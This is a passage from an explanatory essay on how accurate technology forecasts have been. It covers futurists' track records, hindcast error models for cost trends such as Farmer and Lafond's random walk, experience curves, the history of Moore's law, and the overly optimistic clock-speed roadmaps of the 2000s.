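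Kurzweil grades his other forecasts of raw speed more generously. He expected supercomputers to reach 20 petaFLOP/s by 2009 and marks this "essentially correct" because IBM was building Sequoia, a machine of that speed due to start running in 2012. By his own account, Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of late 2010. He also expected networks of idle computers to match the human brain, which he puts at 20 petaFLOP/s. He marks that forecast correct, although the fastest such network he cites ran at 3.9 petaFLOP/s.

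### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

To avoid selecting forecasters for having been right, Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than their predictions. The research firm Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. It graded each forecast as right, wrong or ambiguous, rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, and offered readers money for finding mistakes.

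Among forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. The impressive successes include Asimov's 1964 forecast that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people making a modest effort, and that their record gives no reason to dismiss long-run forecasts in general.

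Luu's main objection is that Karnofsky leaves out forecasts that Arb graded "ambiguous or near miss", even though near misses are misses. If 40 forecasts were right, 40 wrong and 20 in between, leaving out the 20 would give a success rate of 50%, while counting them all as misses would give 40%. Luu also found that some of the successes were hardly forecasts, such as the statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full.

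Readers found errors in both directions. Heinlein had forecast that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb graded this forecast correct because of autopilots and an air force command plane. A reader objected that it was wrong, and Arb agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, which removes the forecast from Karnofsky's count.

The choice of writers may also be biased. Another reader suggested that science fiction authors are more likely to become classics if their imagined futures still seem plausible decades later. The timing of the forecasts is largely untested, because most had no date. For those, Arb used the average horizon of the same author's dated forecasts, so a grader could not tell whether the author had expected the event in 20 years or 60.

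Karnofsky accepts that there is no clear benchmark for a good score and invites readers to judge for themselves how difficult the forecasts were. His verdict of "fine" is therefore an impression rather than a measurement. The study does show that some people have made specific, non-obvious and correct forecasts several decades ahead, but not how to recognise them in advance.

Karnofsky also argues that recent forecasts about AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them and trained themselves to estimate probabilities. Luu replies that this helps only if the inputs are sound. In one model used for these forecasts, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% if hardware stopped improving and 88% if computing became free and unlimited. Luu considers the model's assumption about future hardware little better than a guess.

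### Evidence from larger collections

Some researchers avoid many of these problems by collecting forecasts in order to test them. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* (Naik, 2014) surveys such work in connection with a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

The best-known example is Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasting, which gathered about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Because Tetlock set the questions beforehand, he could compare the answers with a baseline. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. The 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about AI training compute also set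 its questions beforehand.

Naik also describes the Makridakis Competitions, in which researchers tested forecasting methods on many time series, including 3,003 in the third competition. Complicated statistical methods were not reliably better than simple ones, and combinations of methods did better on average than the methods they combined. These results support using simple trends as a baseline, although most of the series had nothing to do with computers.

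The largest study of technology forecasts in Naik's survey is a 2012 report by Carie Mullins for the Tauri Group, a consultancy. Mullins kept only forecasts that were specific and complete enough to check, which left 2,092. Forecasts based on numerical trends came true more often than forecasts based on other methods, including expert opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than longer ones. Forecasters more often gave dates that were too late than too early, whereas Kurzweil usually erred in the other direction. Because Mullins excluded vague forecasts, the results do not apply to the looser statements in popular books, but they are a better guide to forecasts that give a number and a date.

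### Did computing forecasts do better?

The best evidence that computing forecasts did well is Albright's finding that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication proved correct. Albright attributes this to steady gains in performance and falling costs that were already visible in 1967. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication and the business use of computers, and some of its lowest to those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives, which had no such trend to follow.

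Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in forecasts of military technology. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they had experts grade forecasts from the 1990s about the period up to 2020. They judged overall accuracy to be quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. Karnofsky cites success rates of 76% and 37% from two papers, including this one, and the 76% is almost certainly Kott and Perconti's.

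Kurzweil's record does not fit this pattern. He graded 19 of his 26 forecasts about computers for 2009 (73%) as fully correct, compared with 96 of the other 121 (79%). Many of the 26 concern products and habits, such as whether people would dictate most of their text, which depend on what customers want as well as on faster chips. The physicist Michio Kaku made a more direct forecast in 1997, that microprocessors would cost about one cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020, and Luu marks it wrong.

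Computing forecasts probably came true more often than other technology forecasts, but the evidence is thin. Albright's result comes from one book, and computers and communication were only part of its list of 100 forecasts. If they made up 20 of the 100, a success rate of 80% would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 58% to 92%. Even that range assumes that the forecasts were independent, although cheaper electronics helped many of them come true together.

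A high success rate for verbal forecasts is also weak evidence that numerical ones are reliable. Businesses would have adopted computers widely by 2000 whether computing had become a thousand times cheaper since 1967 or a million times cheaper. Kahn and Wiener would have been right either way, but a company that had planned around the wrong figure would have been off by a factor of a thousand.

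## Measuring how far trend forecasts miss

When a forecast gives a number, graders can measure how far it missed. The usual measure is the log error, the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects some amount of computer memory to cost $1. Using natural logarithms, the log error is 2.3 if the memory costs $10 and −2.3 if it costs 10 cents. The two errors count equally because the forecast is off by a factor of ten in both cases.

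Most old forecasts are in words rather than numbers, so researchers test numerical forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means applying a rule to old data as if the later data were unknown.

### Hindcasting step by step

Suppose a researcher has a product's price for every year from 1970 to 1999 and wants to test the rule "the average rate of the last five years will continue".

1. The researcher starts at the end of 1975 and hides all later prices. The six prices from 1970 to 1975 give five yearly changes.
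2. The average of those changes, in logarithms, is the estimated trend.
3. The researcher extends this trend from the 1975 price to 1976, 1977 and every later year up to 1999.
4. The researcher compares these forecasts with the real prices and records the log error at each horizon, from one year to 24.
5. The researcher moves on to 1976, estimates a new trend from the prices of 1971 to 1976, and repeats the process until the data run out.

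The 30 prices yield 300 forecasts, but these are weaker evidence than 300 unrelated forecasts would be, because one price jump in 1985 would throw off dozens of them at once. Still, hindcasting is a much harder test than fitting a curve to known points. Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting rules this way. One rule, which made cost depend on both time and total past production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from their comparison.

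### A model in which shocks accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used hindcasts to work out how wide the range around a trend forecast should be. They started from a simple model, called a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative if the cost is falling. A drift of −0.50 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50), or 0.61, each year, so the cost falls by 39% a year. The last term, n(t), is a random yearly shock. Its standard deviation, K, is the technology's yearly volatility.

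Most earlier researchers had instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

The two equations look alike, but they treat bad luck differently. Suppose a factory fire pushes the price of memory 20% above its trend. In the straight-line model, the fire affects only that year, and next year's expected price is back on the old line. In the random walk, the price starts falling again from its new, higher level, and it stays 20% above the old trend unless later shocks happen to cancel the effect. The cost after t years therefore contains every shock so far:

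y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

If a forecaster knew the exact drift, uncertainty under the straight-line model would be the same ten years ahead as one year ahead. Under the random walk, it would grow with the square root of the horizon, so it would be about three times as large at ten years as at one.

The models also start their forecasts from different points. Nagy and colleagues fitted straight lines, including one to solar electricity costs up to 2009. Those costs had recently risen above the line, so the forecast for the next year dropped sharply back to it. A random walk would have started from the latest cost, which Farmer and Lafond found gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

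### The error formula

If the random walk is right, the typical size of the log error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ (tau) is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new shock with variance K², so τ years add τK². The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend. The average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats that error in each of the τ years, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two variances add because the trend error depends only on past shocks.

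With 20 past changes, the terms grow like this:

| Horizon in years | From future shocks (τ) | From a wrong trend (τ²/20) | Typical error, as a multiple of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.3 |

At short horizons, future shocks matter more than the uncertain trend. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the data, and beyond that the trend term is larger. Forecasts based on short records reach that point sooner. Epoch AI's estimate that the price-performance of AI chips grows by 49% a year uses only about three years of sales. For a ten-year forecast from three yearly changes, the trend term would be 33 and the shock term 10.

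The first and last years of a short record also have a lot of influence on the forecast. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, because the values in between cancel out. If the first price was 20% above its trend, a ten-year forecast would be off by a factor of 1.44 with five past changes, but by only 1.1 with 20.

### When one bad year follows another

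The basic formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In practice a shortage may begin in one year and get worse in the next. Yearly averages also create some correlation by themselves, since a price rise in December hardly affects that year's average but raises the whole of the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

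Here v(t) is the new shock, and θ (theta) is the share of last year's shock that pushes the cost again in the same direction. In the error formula, the term τ + τ²/m then becomes A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

With θ = 0, this is the original formula. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 fit best. A shock of size 1 then moves the cost by 1 this year and another 0.63 next year, so its lasting effect is 1.63. But a forecaster who measures volatility from yearly changes gets only √(1 + 0.63²), or 1.18, times the size of a new shock. At long horizons, true errors are therefore about 1.63/1.18 = 1.4 times as large as the original formula predicts.

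### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Many of the series were short, so they estimated each trend from only five yearly changes, which left more years to forecast. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own recent volatility so that they could test errors for memory chips and milk together.

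Because the forecasts overlap, standard statistical tests would have exaggerated the amount of evidence. Farmer and Lafond instead used the model to simulate price histories of the same lengths as the real ones, made hindcasts from them, and repeated this thousands of times. The real errors count against the model only if they fall outside the spread of the simulated errors.

The basic formula failed this test. It predicted roughly how errors grow with the horizon, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at horizons of three to 20 years. Errors at one and two years were somewhat larger than predicted but still within the simulated spread. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors, so the formula was bound to get their overall size about right. Stronger evidence for the formula is that a single value worked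 across 20 horizons and that it also correctly predicted the mix of small and large errors.

The value of θ is a little suspicious. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it for each technology separately, the average was only about 0.25, which the test rejected as too low to explain the errors. The discrepancy may arise only because short series give poor estimates of θ. But something the model leaves out, such as a changing trend, would also make the errors larger and raise the θ needed to explain them. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

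Forecast errors shrank as the number of past changes used to make the forecasts rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as the formula predicts. If rates of progress had changed often, older data would have been misleading and errors would have stopped shrinking.

At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the difference could easily be due to chance. Beyond that, the evidence of a bias is stronger, though it comes from fewer technologies.

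### Two ten-year forecasts

The formula can turn a trend into a range, as shown below for two of the 53 technologies, the transistor and DRAM (the main type of computer memory). The drift and volatility are Farmer and Lafond's estimates. The calculation assumes that a forecaster has data on 20 past yearly changes and that shocks are independent.

| Step | Transistor price | DRAM price |
|---|---|---|
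| Drift μ | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Volatility K | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Expected change in the logarithm over ten years, 10 × μ | −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Expected fall in price, e^5.0 and e^4.5 | about 150-fold | about 90-fold |
| √(10 + 10²/20) = √15 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Typical log error, K × 3.87 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| Margin for a 95% range, typical error × 2.093 | 1.95 | 3.08 |
| Fall in the logarithm, low to high | 3.05 to 6.95 | 1.42 to 7.58 |
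| Fall in price, low to high | about 21- to 1,040-fold | about 4- to 1,960-fold |

The multiplier of 2.093 comes from Student's t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of past changes). It would be 1.96 for a bell curve with a known spread. The range is wider because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same 20 changes.

These ranges are very wide, even though transistors and memory are famous for steady progress. The DRAM range is equivalent to prices falling by between 13% and 53% a year. A buyer could be confident that memory would get cheaper but could not sensibly budget for a particular price in the tenth year.

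Allowing for correlated shocks with θ = 0.63 widens the ranges further, to about 11- to 2,010-fold for transistors and 1.4- to 5,600-fold for DRAM. These ranges may be too cautious, because Farmer and Lafond's separate estimates of θ for the two series are only 0.19 and 0.14. But the hindcast errors across all technologies support the higher value, which is also safer for planning. Memory prices did later fall far more slowly than the DRAM trend.

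Technologies that improve faster tend to have larger forecast errors. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (K) rises almost in proportion to the speed of improvement, and is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly decline in the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

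Forecasts for a technology that improves more slowly have narrower ranges, but the direction of change can be less certain. The price of solar panels had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond used 33 past changes and θ = 0.63 to estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The price was likely to fall more than fivefold in that time, but the typical yearly shock was larger than the average yearly decline, so a long run of upward shocks could have cancelled the fall.

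### Experience curves hardly do better

A forecaster who knows how much of a product the industry will make could use Wright's law instead of a time trend. Production data ought to help because they add information beyond the date.

The choice of forecasting rule made little difference in practice. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law produced the best forecasts for their 62 technologies, with Moore's law close behind but somewhat worse at long horizons. A rule based only on each year's production, which would suit an industry where large factories make products cheap, did worse at short horizons, but not dramatically. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Someone judging a forecast will therefore usually learn more from the technology's past volatility than from the forecaster's choice of rule.

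Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 technologies, using the random walk instead of the straight line. They based the Wright's law forecasts on the true production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have. Despite this large advantage, its errors were only slightly smaller than the other rule's. The two rules tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

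Their estimates for individual technologies show that production explains little. The figures below are the yearly volatility that each rule leaves unexplained, so lower is better.

| Technology | Time trend | Experience curve |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Solar panels | 0.153 | 0.145 |

Production data slightly reduce the unexplained volatility of transistor prices but hardly reduce that of memory prices. For hard disks and laser diodes, the experience curve, which relates price to cumulative production, performs worse than a trend based on time alone.

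A forecast based on total past production looks like a time trend because the total grows very smoothly, even when yearly production does not. One good or bad year changes the total only a little. Lafond and colleagues show that the volatility of growth in total production is approximately the volatility of growth in yearly production multiplied by √tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate. If yearly production grows by 10% on average, with a volatility of about 10 percentage points, the volatility of growth in the total is only about 2 points.

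The test could not separate the rules because they disagree only when production speeds up or slows down, and the data contain few such cases. The result therefore does not show that production is irrelevant. The data also cannot show whether higher production lowers costs or lower costs raise production, because a product that gets cheaper for other reasons will sell more.

Using Wright's law for a real forecast also requires forecasting production, which adds error. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, have developed a tested method for technologies whose use follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Their 90% range for the electricity that solar power will supply in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread.

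The forecaster must also decide whose production to count. Manufacturers might learn from production worldwide, or mainly from production in their own country or of their own type of product. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Different reasonable choices led to materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed learning rate. Similarly, a forecaster of AI chip costs could count only AI chips or all advanced chips.

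### Models against experts

Trend rules extrapolate from past data without using any other knowledge of the technology, so an engineer who knows about a new design or a coming shortage might forecast better. Meng and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared costs in 2019 with forecasts that experts had made up to ten years earlier, and with forecasts that time trends and experience curves would have given from the data available then.

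The models outperformed the experts. The models' ranges, which were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges. Their middle forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the work. Six related technologies judged in a single year are a small sample, and the researchers warn against concluding that models always outperform experts.

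Part of the experts' problem was overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews also found that outcomes fell outside experts' ranges too often. A model's range is calculated from past errors, so it is wide when past data were erratic, whereas an expert has to imagine ways of being wrong, and most people imagine too few. Trend rules also beat individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament that included questions on AI training compute.

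Experts may do better if they judge a technology's traits instead of estimating its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar traits. When the method was tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. It could help with a new kind of computer, which has no price history to use in the random-walk formula.

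Both the expert and model forecasts in Meng and colleagues' study were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were above the true cost in 2019. The researchers think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as governments and buyers pushed clean technologies harder than before. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested an experience-curve model on wind turbine costs and found that its forecasts also tended to be too high, although by no more than chance could explain. Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon forecasts were too optimistic, since progress was slower than expected. A forecaster therefore cannot correct trend forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

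### How far the test applies to computing

Farmer and Lafond chose their technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13 of the 66, including nuclear power, crude oil, sugar and corn, because the full record showed no clear improvement. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would fail that check. Farmer and Lafond would have excluded a product whose price fell for ten years and then climbed back, along with the large forecast errors it produced. They repeated the analysis with random halves of the remaining 53 and got similar results, but this doesn't show how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

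The original data may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data, which largely overlap with Farmer and Lafond's, came from published studies of experience curves. Researchers are more likely to publish an experience curve for a product whose costs follow one.

Although there are 6,391 forecasts in total, the evidence for long horizons is thin. Testing a ten-year forecast from five past changes takes 16 years of data, and only 26 of the 53 series are that long. Only nine are long enough for a 20-year forecast. Those nine yield 121 forecasts at that horizon, 54 of them about milk in the United States. Giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern, but the 20-year results still come from only nine technologies.

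Computing is also a small part of the sample. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and Farmer and Lafond class only four as hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year, so they don't cover the oil crises that followed. Chemical makers share raw materials and customers, so their prices may have moved together. If they did, the 39 series amount to fewer than 39 separate tests.

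The model's most serious gap for a computing forecast is its constant drift, because real trends sometimes change permanently. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the cost of onshore wind power had recently fallen by 35% to 46% with each doubling of total capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Most experts had not predicted this. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds signs of a similar change in space launch, where costs seem to have fallen faster with experience since 2010. In its central forecast, launch costs fall from about $3,800 per kilogram today to $300 in 2040 if the total weight sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average rate from 2010 to 2025.

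Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several clear breaks of this kind. The hindcasts spanned these breaks, so the measured errors, and the value of θ chosen to match those errors, already include their effects. They think such breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting impossible.

This is a good answer for an average technology. Suppose the yearly drift in transistor prices had halved, from −0.50 to −0.25, just after the ten-year forecast above. With no other shocks, the price would have fallen about 12-fold instead of 150-fold. That is outside the basic range of 21- to 1,040-fold but just inside the range of 11- to 2,010-fold that allows for correlated shocks, so the wider range can cover quite a severe break in the trend.

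The wider range works less well for a technology whose trend is unusually likely to break. It reflects how often trends broke across 53 mostly mature products, and it cannot account for a specific reason to expect a change, such as transistors approaching a physical limit or buyers running out of money. A forecaster with such a reason should extend the range further in the direction the change would push the price.

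## Forecasts of transistor counts and processor speed

A forecast that doubles Intel's 1971 transistor count every two years has stayed within a factor of six of the actual count on the largest ordinary chips for more than fifty years. The chip industry's forecasts of processor speed were seven times too high after eleven years. Transistor counts and processor speed had risen together until the early 2000s, and forecasters often treated them as one quantity.

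### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore wrote that the chip with the lowest cost per component held 50 components, and he forecast about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975. This implied slightly more than ten doublings in ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine actual doublings, or roughly 500-fold growth. On that count, the forecast was too high by a factor of about two, a log error of −0.7.

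Moore's own check in 1975 was more favorable to his forecast, but the latest point on its graph was a different sort of chip, a memory made of charge-coupled devices, which store data as packets of electric charge. This chip was among the most complex of the day but did not have the cheapest components, and memories of this type soon failed commercially.

Moore's 1975 forecast was better founded than an extrapolation of past growth, because he split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely. Together these changes multiplied the number of components per chip by 640. Wasting less space accounted for the remaining factor of about 100, but Moore expected it to contribute at most another factor of four. Larger area and finer lines alone would have doubled the count every 1.7 years,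 and Moore forecast that it would be doubling about every two years by 1980.

The slowdown came almost immediately because the charge-coupled memories failed. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 2.1 million in 1985. The one-megabit memory chips that reached the market around then had about two million components, with a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Moore's forecast of "several million" was a little high. If the count had kept doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that, it would have reached nearly 12 million by 1985.

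### From 2,300 transistors to 336 billion

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, according to a lecture by Intel (2003). The table compares the transistor counts of large later chips with what they would be if that number had doubled every two years. The counts up to 2005 come from *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), and the 2016 count comes from *Looking to the Future* (2016).

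| Year | Forecast | Actual count | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million (Intel) | 0.5 |
| 1997 | 19 million | 7.5 million (Intel) | 0.4 |
| 2001 | 75 million | 42 million (Intel) | 0.6 |
| 2005 | 301 million | 1.7 billion (Intel) | 5.6 |
| 2016 | 13.6 billion | 15 billion (Nvidia P100) | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 38.6 billion | 39.5 billion (AMD Epyc "Rome") | 1.0 |
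| 2026 | 437 billion | 336 billion (Nvidia Rubin) | 0.8 |

The transistor count grew about 146 million-fold in 55 years, doubling every 2.03 years on average. The largest error is for 2005. That year's chip was probably an Intel Itanium server processor, with most of its transistors in built-in memory.

The close match in 2019 depends on what counts as a chip. AMD's processor consists of nine pieces of silicon in one package, and none of them comes close to the forecast alone. In the same year, however, the start-up Cerebras made a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips. It had 1.2 trillion transistors, 31 times the forecast. By 2026 the definition matters for leading AI chips too. Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon, so the forecast is at least 2.6 times too high for either piece.

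### Is the record as good as its reputation?

Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looks more exact than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has a few points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that hardly any products from those years came close to the limit of what factories could make, so it made sense to leave them out of a graph of that limit. In 1977, Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without this explanation. Readers then took it as a record of chips in general, though a graph of all chips would have looked much less regular.

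Moore also knew about products that outsiders had not seen. The last point on the 1965 graph was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released. This knowledge makes his forecasts for the next year or two less impressive, but it cannot explain why his forecast for ten years ahead was accurate.

Mollick also measured the trend using 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. At that rate, density grows about 25-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold if it doubles every two years. The trend was fairly steady, but people settled on its exact rate only after seeing the data.

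Mollick credits competition for much of this steadiness. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit memory chips around 1980, most American firms ran late because they were trying out new techniques. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. A few late firms could previously have delayed a whole generation of chips, but now they lost their customers to competitors.

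Companies also planned to keep up with the law. The industry's joint roadmap, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), addressed what the industry had to develop "to continue to stay on Moore's Law". Intel's chief executive Craig Barrett called the law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into" (quoted in Laws, *Moore's Law@50*, 2015). But planning cannot explain the early record. Moore told Mollick that probably nobody had planned a business around the 1975 forecast.

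Processor speed is a good test of how much planning can achieve, because the industry planned for faster processors just as openly.

### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

Engineers measure clock speed in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps a second. For decades, shrinking transistors let them raise it without making chips hotter. Moore had noticed this by 1965, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in detail, which is now called Dennard scaling.

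Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and cut the voltage in the same proportion:

1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so 2.04 times as many fit in the same space.
2. Each transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.43 times as fast.
3. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance (how much charge the transistor holds at a given voltage) times voltage squared. It falls to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its old value.

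The chip has twice as many transistors and runs 43% faster, but it gets no hotter because the power used per square millimetre stays the same (2.04 × 1.43 × 0.34 ≈ 1).

Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold. To keep transistors fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers have to lower the threshold too, but then more current leaks through when the transistor is off. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group, shows that with continued scaling the threshold would have fallen from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, and leakage would have risen a thousandfold.

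If engineers cut the voltage to 0.85 of its old value in each generation, as Kahng's slides suggest, the energy per switch falls to 0.51 of its old value instead of 0.34. Power per square millimetre then rises by 47% per generation, or nearly fivefold over four generations. Naffziger (2006) gives almost the same figures in an engineering talk. Energy per logic operation had been falling to about 0.35 of its old value in each generation, but Naffziger expected it to fall to 0.5 at best from 2006.

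Chip makers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run all of them faster without overheating the chip. The blog post *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) describes how Intel and AMD instead used the extra transistors to put two processors on one chip.

### Forecasts of clock speed

Yu (1996), writing from Intel, noted that earlier forecasts had underestimated clock speeds, then predicted about 0.9 GHz for 2000. Intel's Pentium 4 came out in November 2000 at 1.5 GHz. The 1999 roadmap was close, forecasting 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 4.15 GHz for 2005, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001). Young gives the actual speeds as 2.0 and 3.8 GHz.

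Later editions were much too optimistic. The table shows their forecasts in GHz, taken from Kahng for the 2001 edition and directly from the 2005 and 2007 editions. The last column gives the fastest processor on sale by each date. From 2010 on, these are IBM mainframe chips, which ran faster than almost anything in a personal computer, so the comparison favours the forecasters. A reader's comment under AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* cites the 5.5 GHz chip, which IBM launched in 2012.

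| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 | 5.5 |

The 2005 edition's forecasts of processor speed were 7 times too high for 2016 and 13 times too high for 2020. Its figure for 2005 was already 37% too high, a larger error than the 1999 edition had made for that year. The 2005 edition had raised the long-run forecasts just as actual speeds were levelling off.

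The error came from how the roadmap calculated clock speed. It calculated how fast a single transistor could switch and assumed that a clock cycle would take as long as 12 simple circuits switching in a row. Transistor speed was due to rise by 17% a year, so the clock forecast rose at about the same rate. The calculation had no limit on heat until 2007, when the roadmap added a maximum of about 200 watts per chip and cut the growth rate to 8% a year, which was still too high.

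The roadmap's forecasters had known about the power problem for years. Kahng said in slides from 2002 that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016 and that clock speed could no longer double with each generation. The roadmap instead attributed the slower growth to the limits of dividing work into smaller steps, which had produced about half of past gains but could not go much further. Its forecast therefore excluded further gains from smaller steps but still included those that depended on voltages continuing to fall.

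Even so, the roadmap was much more accurate than extrapolating the past trend. Clock speeds rose from 100 MHz in 1991 to 2.0 GHz in 2001, or 35% a year. At that rate, they would have reached 179 GHz in 2016, which is 33 times too high, whereas the 2001 roadmap was 5 times too high. The roadmap's engineers knew about one of the limits on clock speed, while the extrapolation ignored all of them. From 2005 on, however, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than every edition of the roadmap.

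The roadmap's numbers could be defended as targets. The 2001 edition warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain, and marks in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. But its foreword also says the document "predicts the main trends", and some readers took the numbers as predictions or even as facts. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* lists the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016 as "data", alongside measurements from earlier years.

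### Intel and 10 GHz

Intel's public forecasts went wrong in the same way. In August 2001 Paul Otellini, then an executive vice president, said the Pentium 4 design would reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). Trade journalists found this plausible. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted 8 to 10 GHz within five years, because Intel's previous design had sped up almost ninefold. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* reported that Intel was expected to sell processors of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade.

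The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 GHz, so Otellini's forecast was 2.6 times too high. In early 2003 Intel unveiled a successor called Tejas that was meant to start at 7 GHz or more, according to TechSpot, but cancelled it in 2004. AnandTech later wrote that the Pentium 4 design had reached its end, "limited by power".

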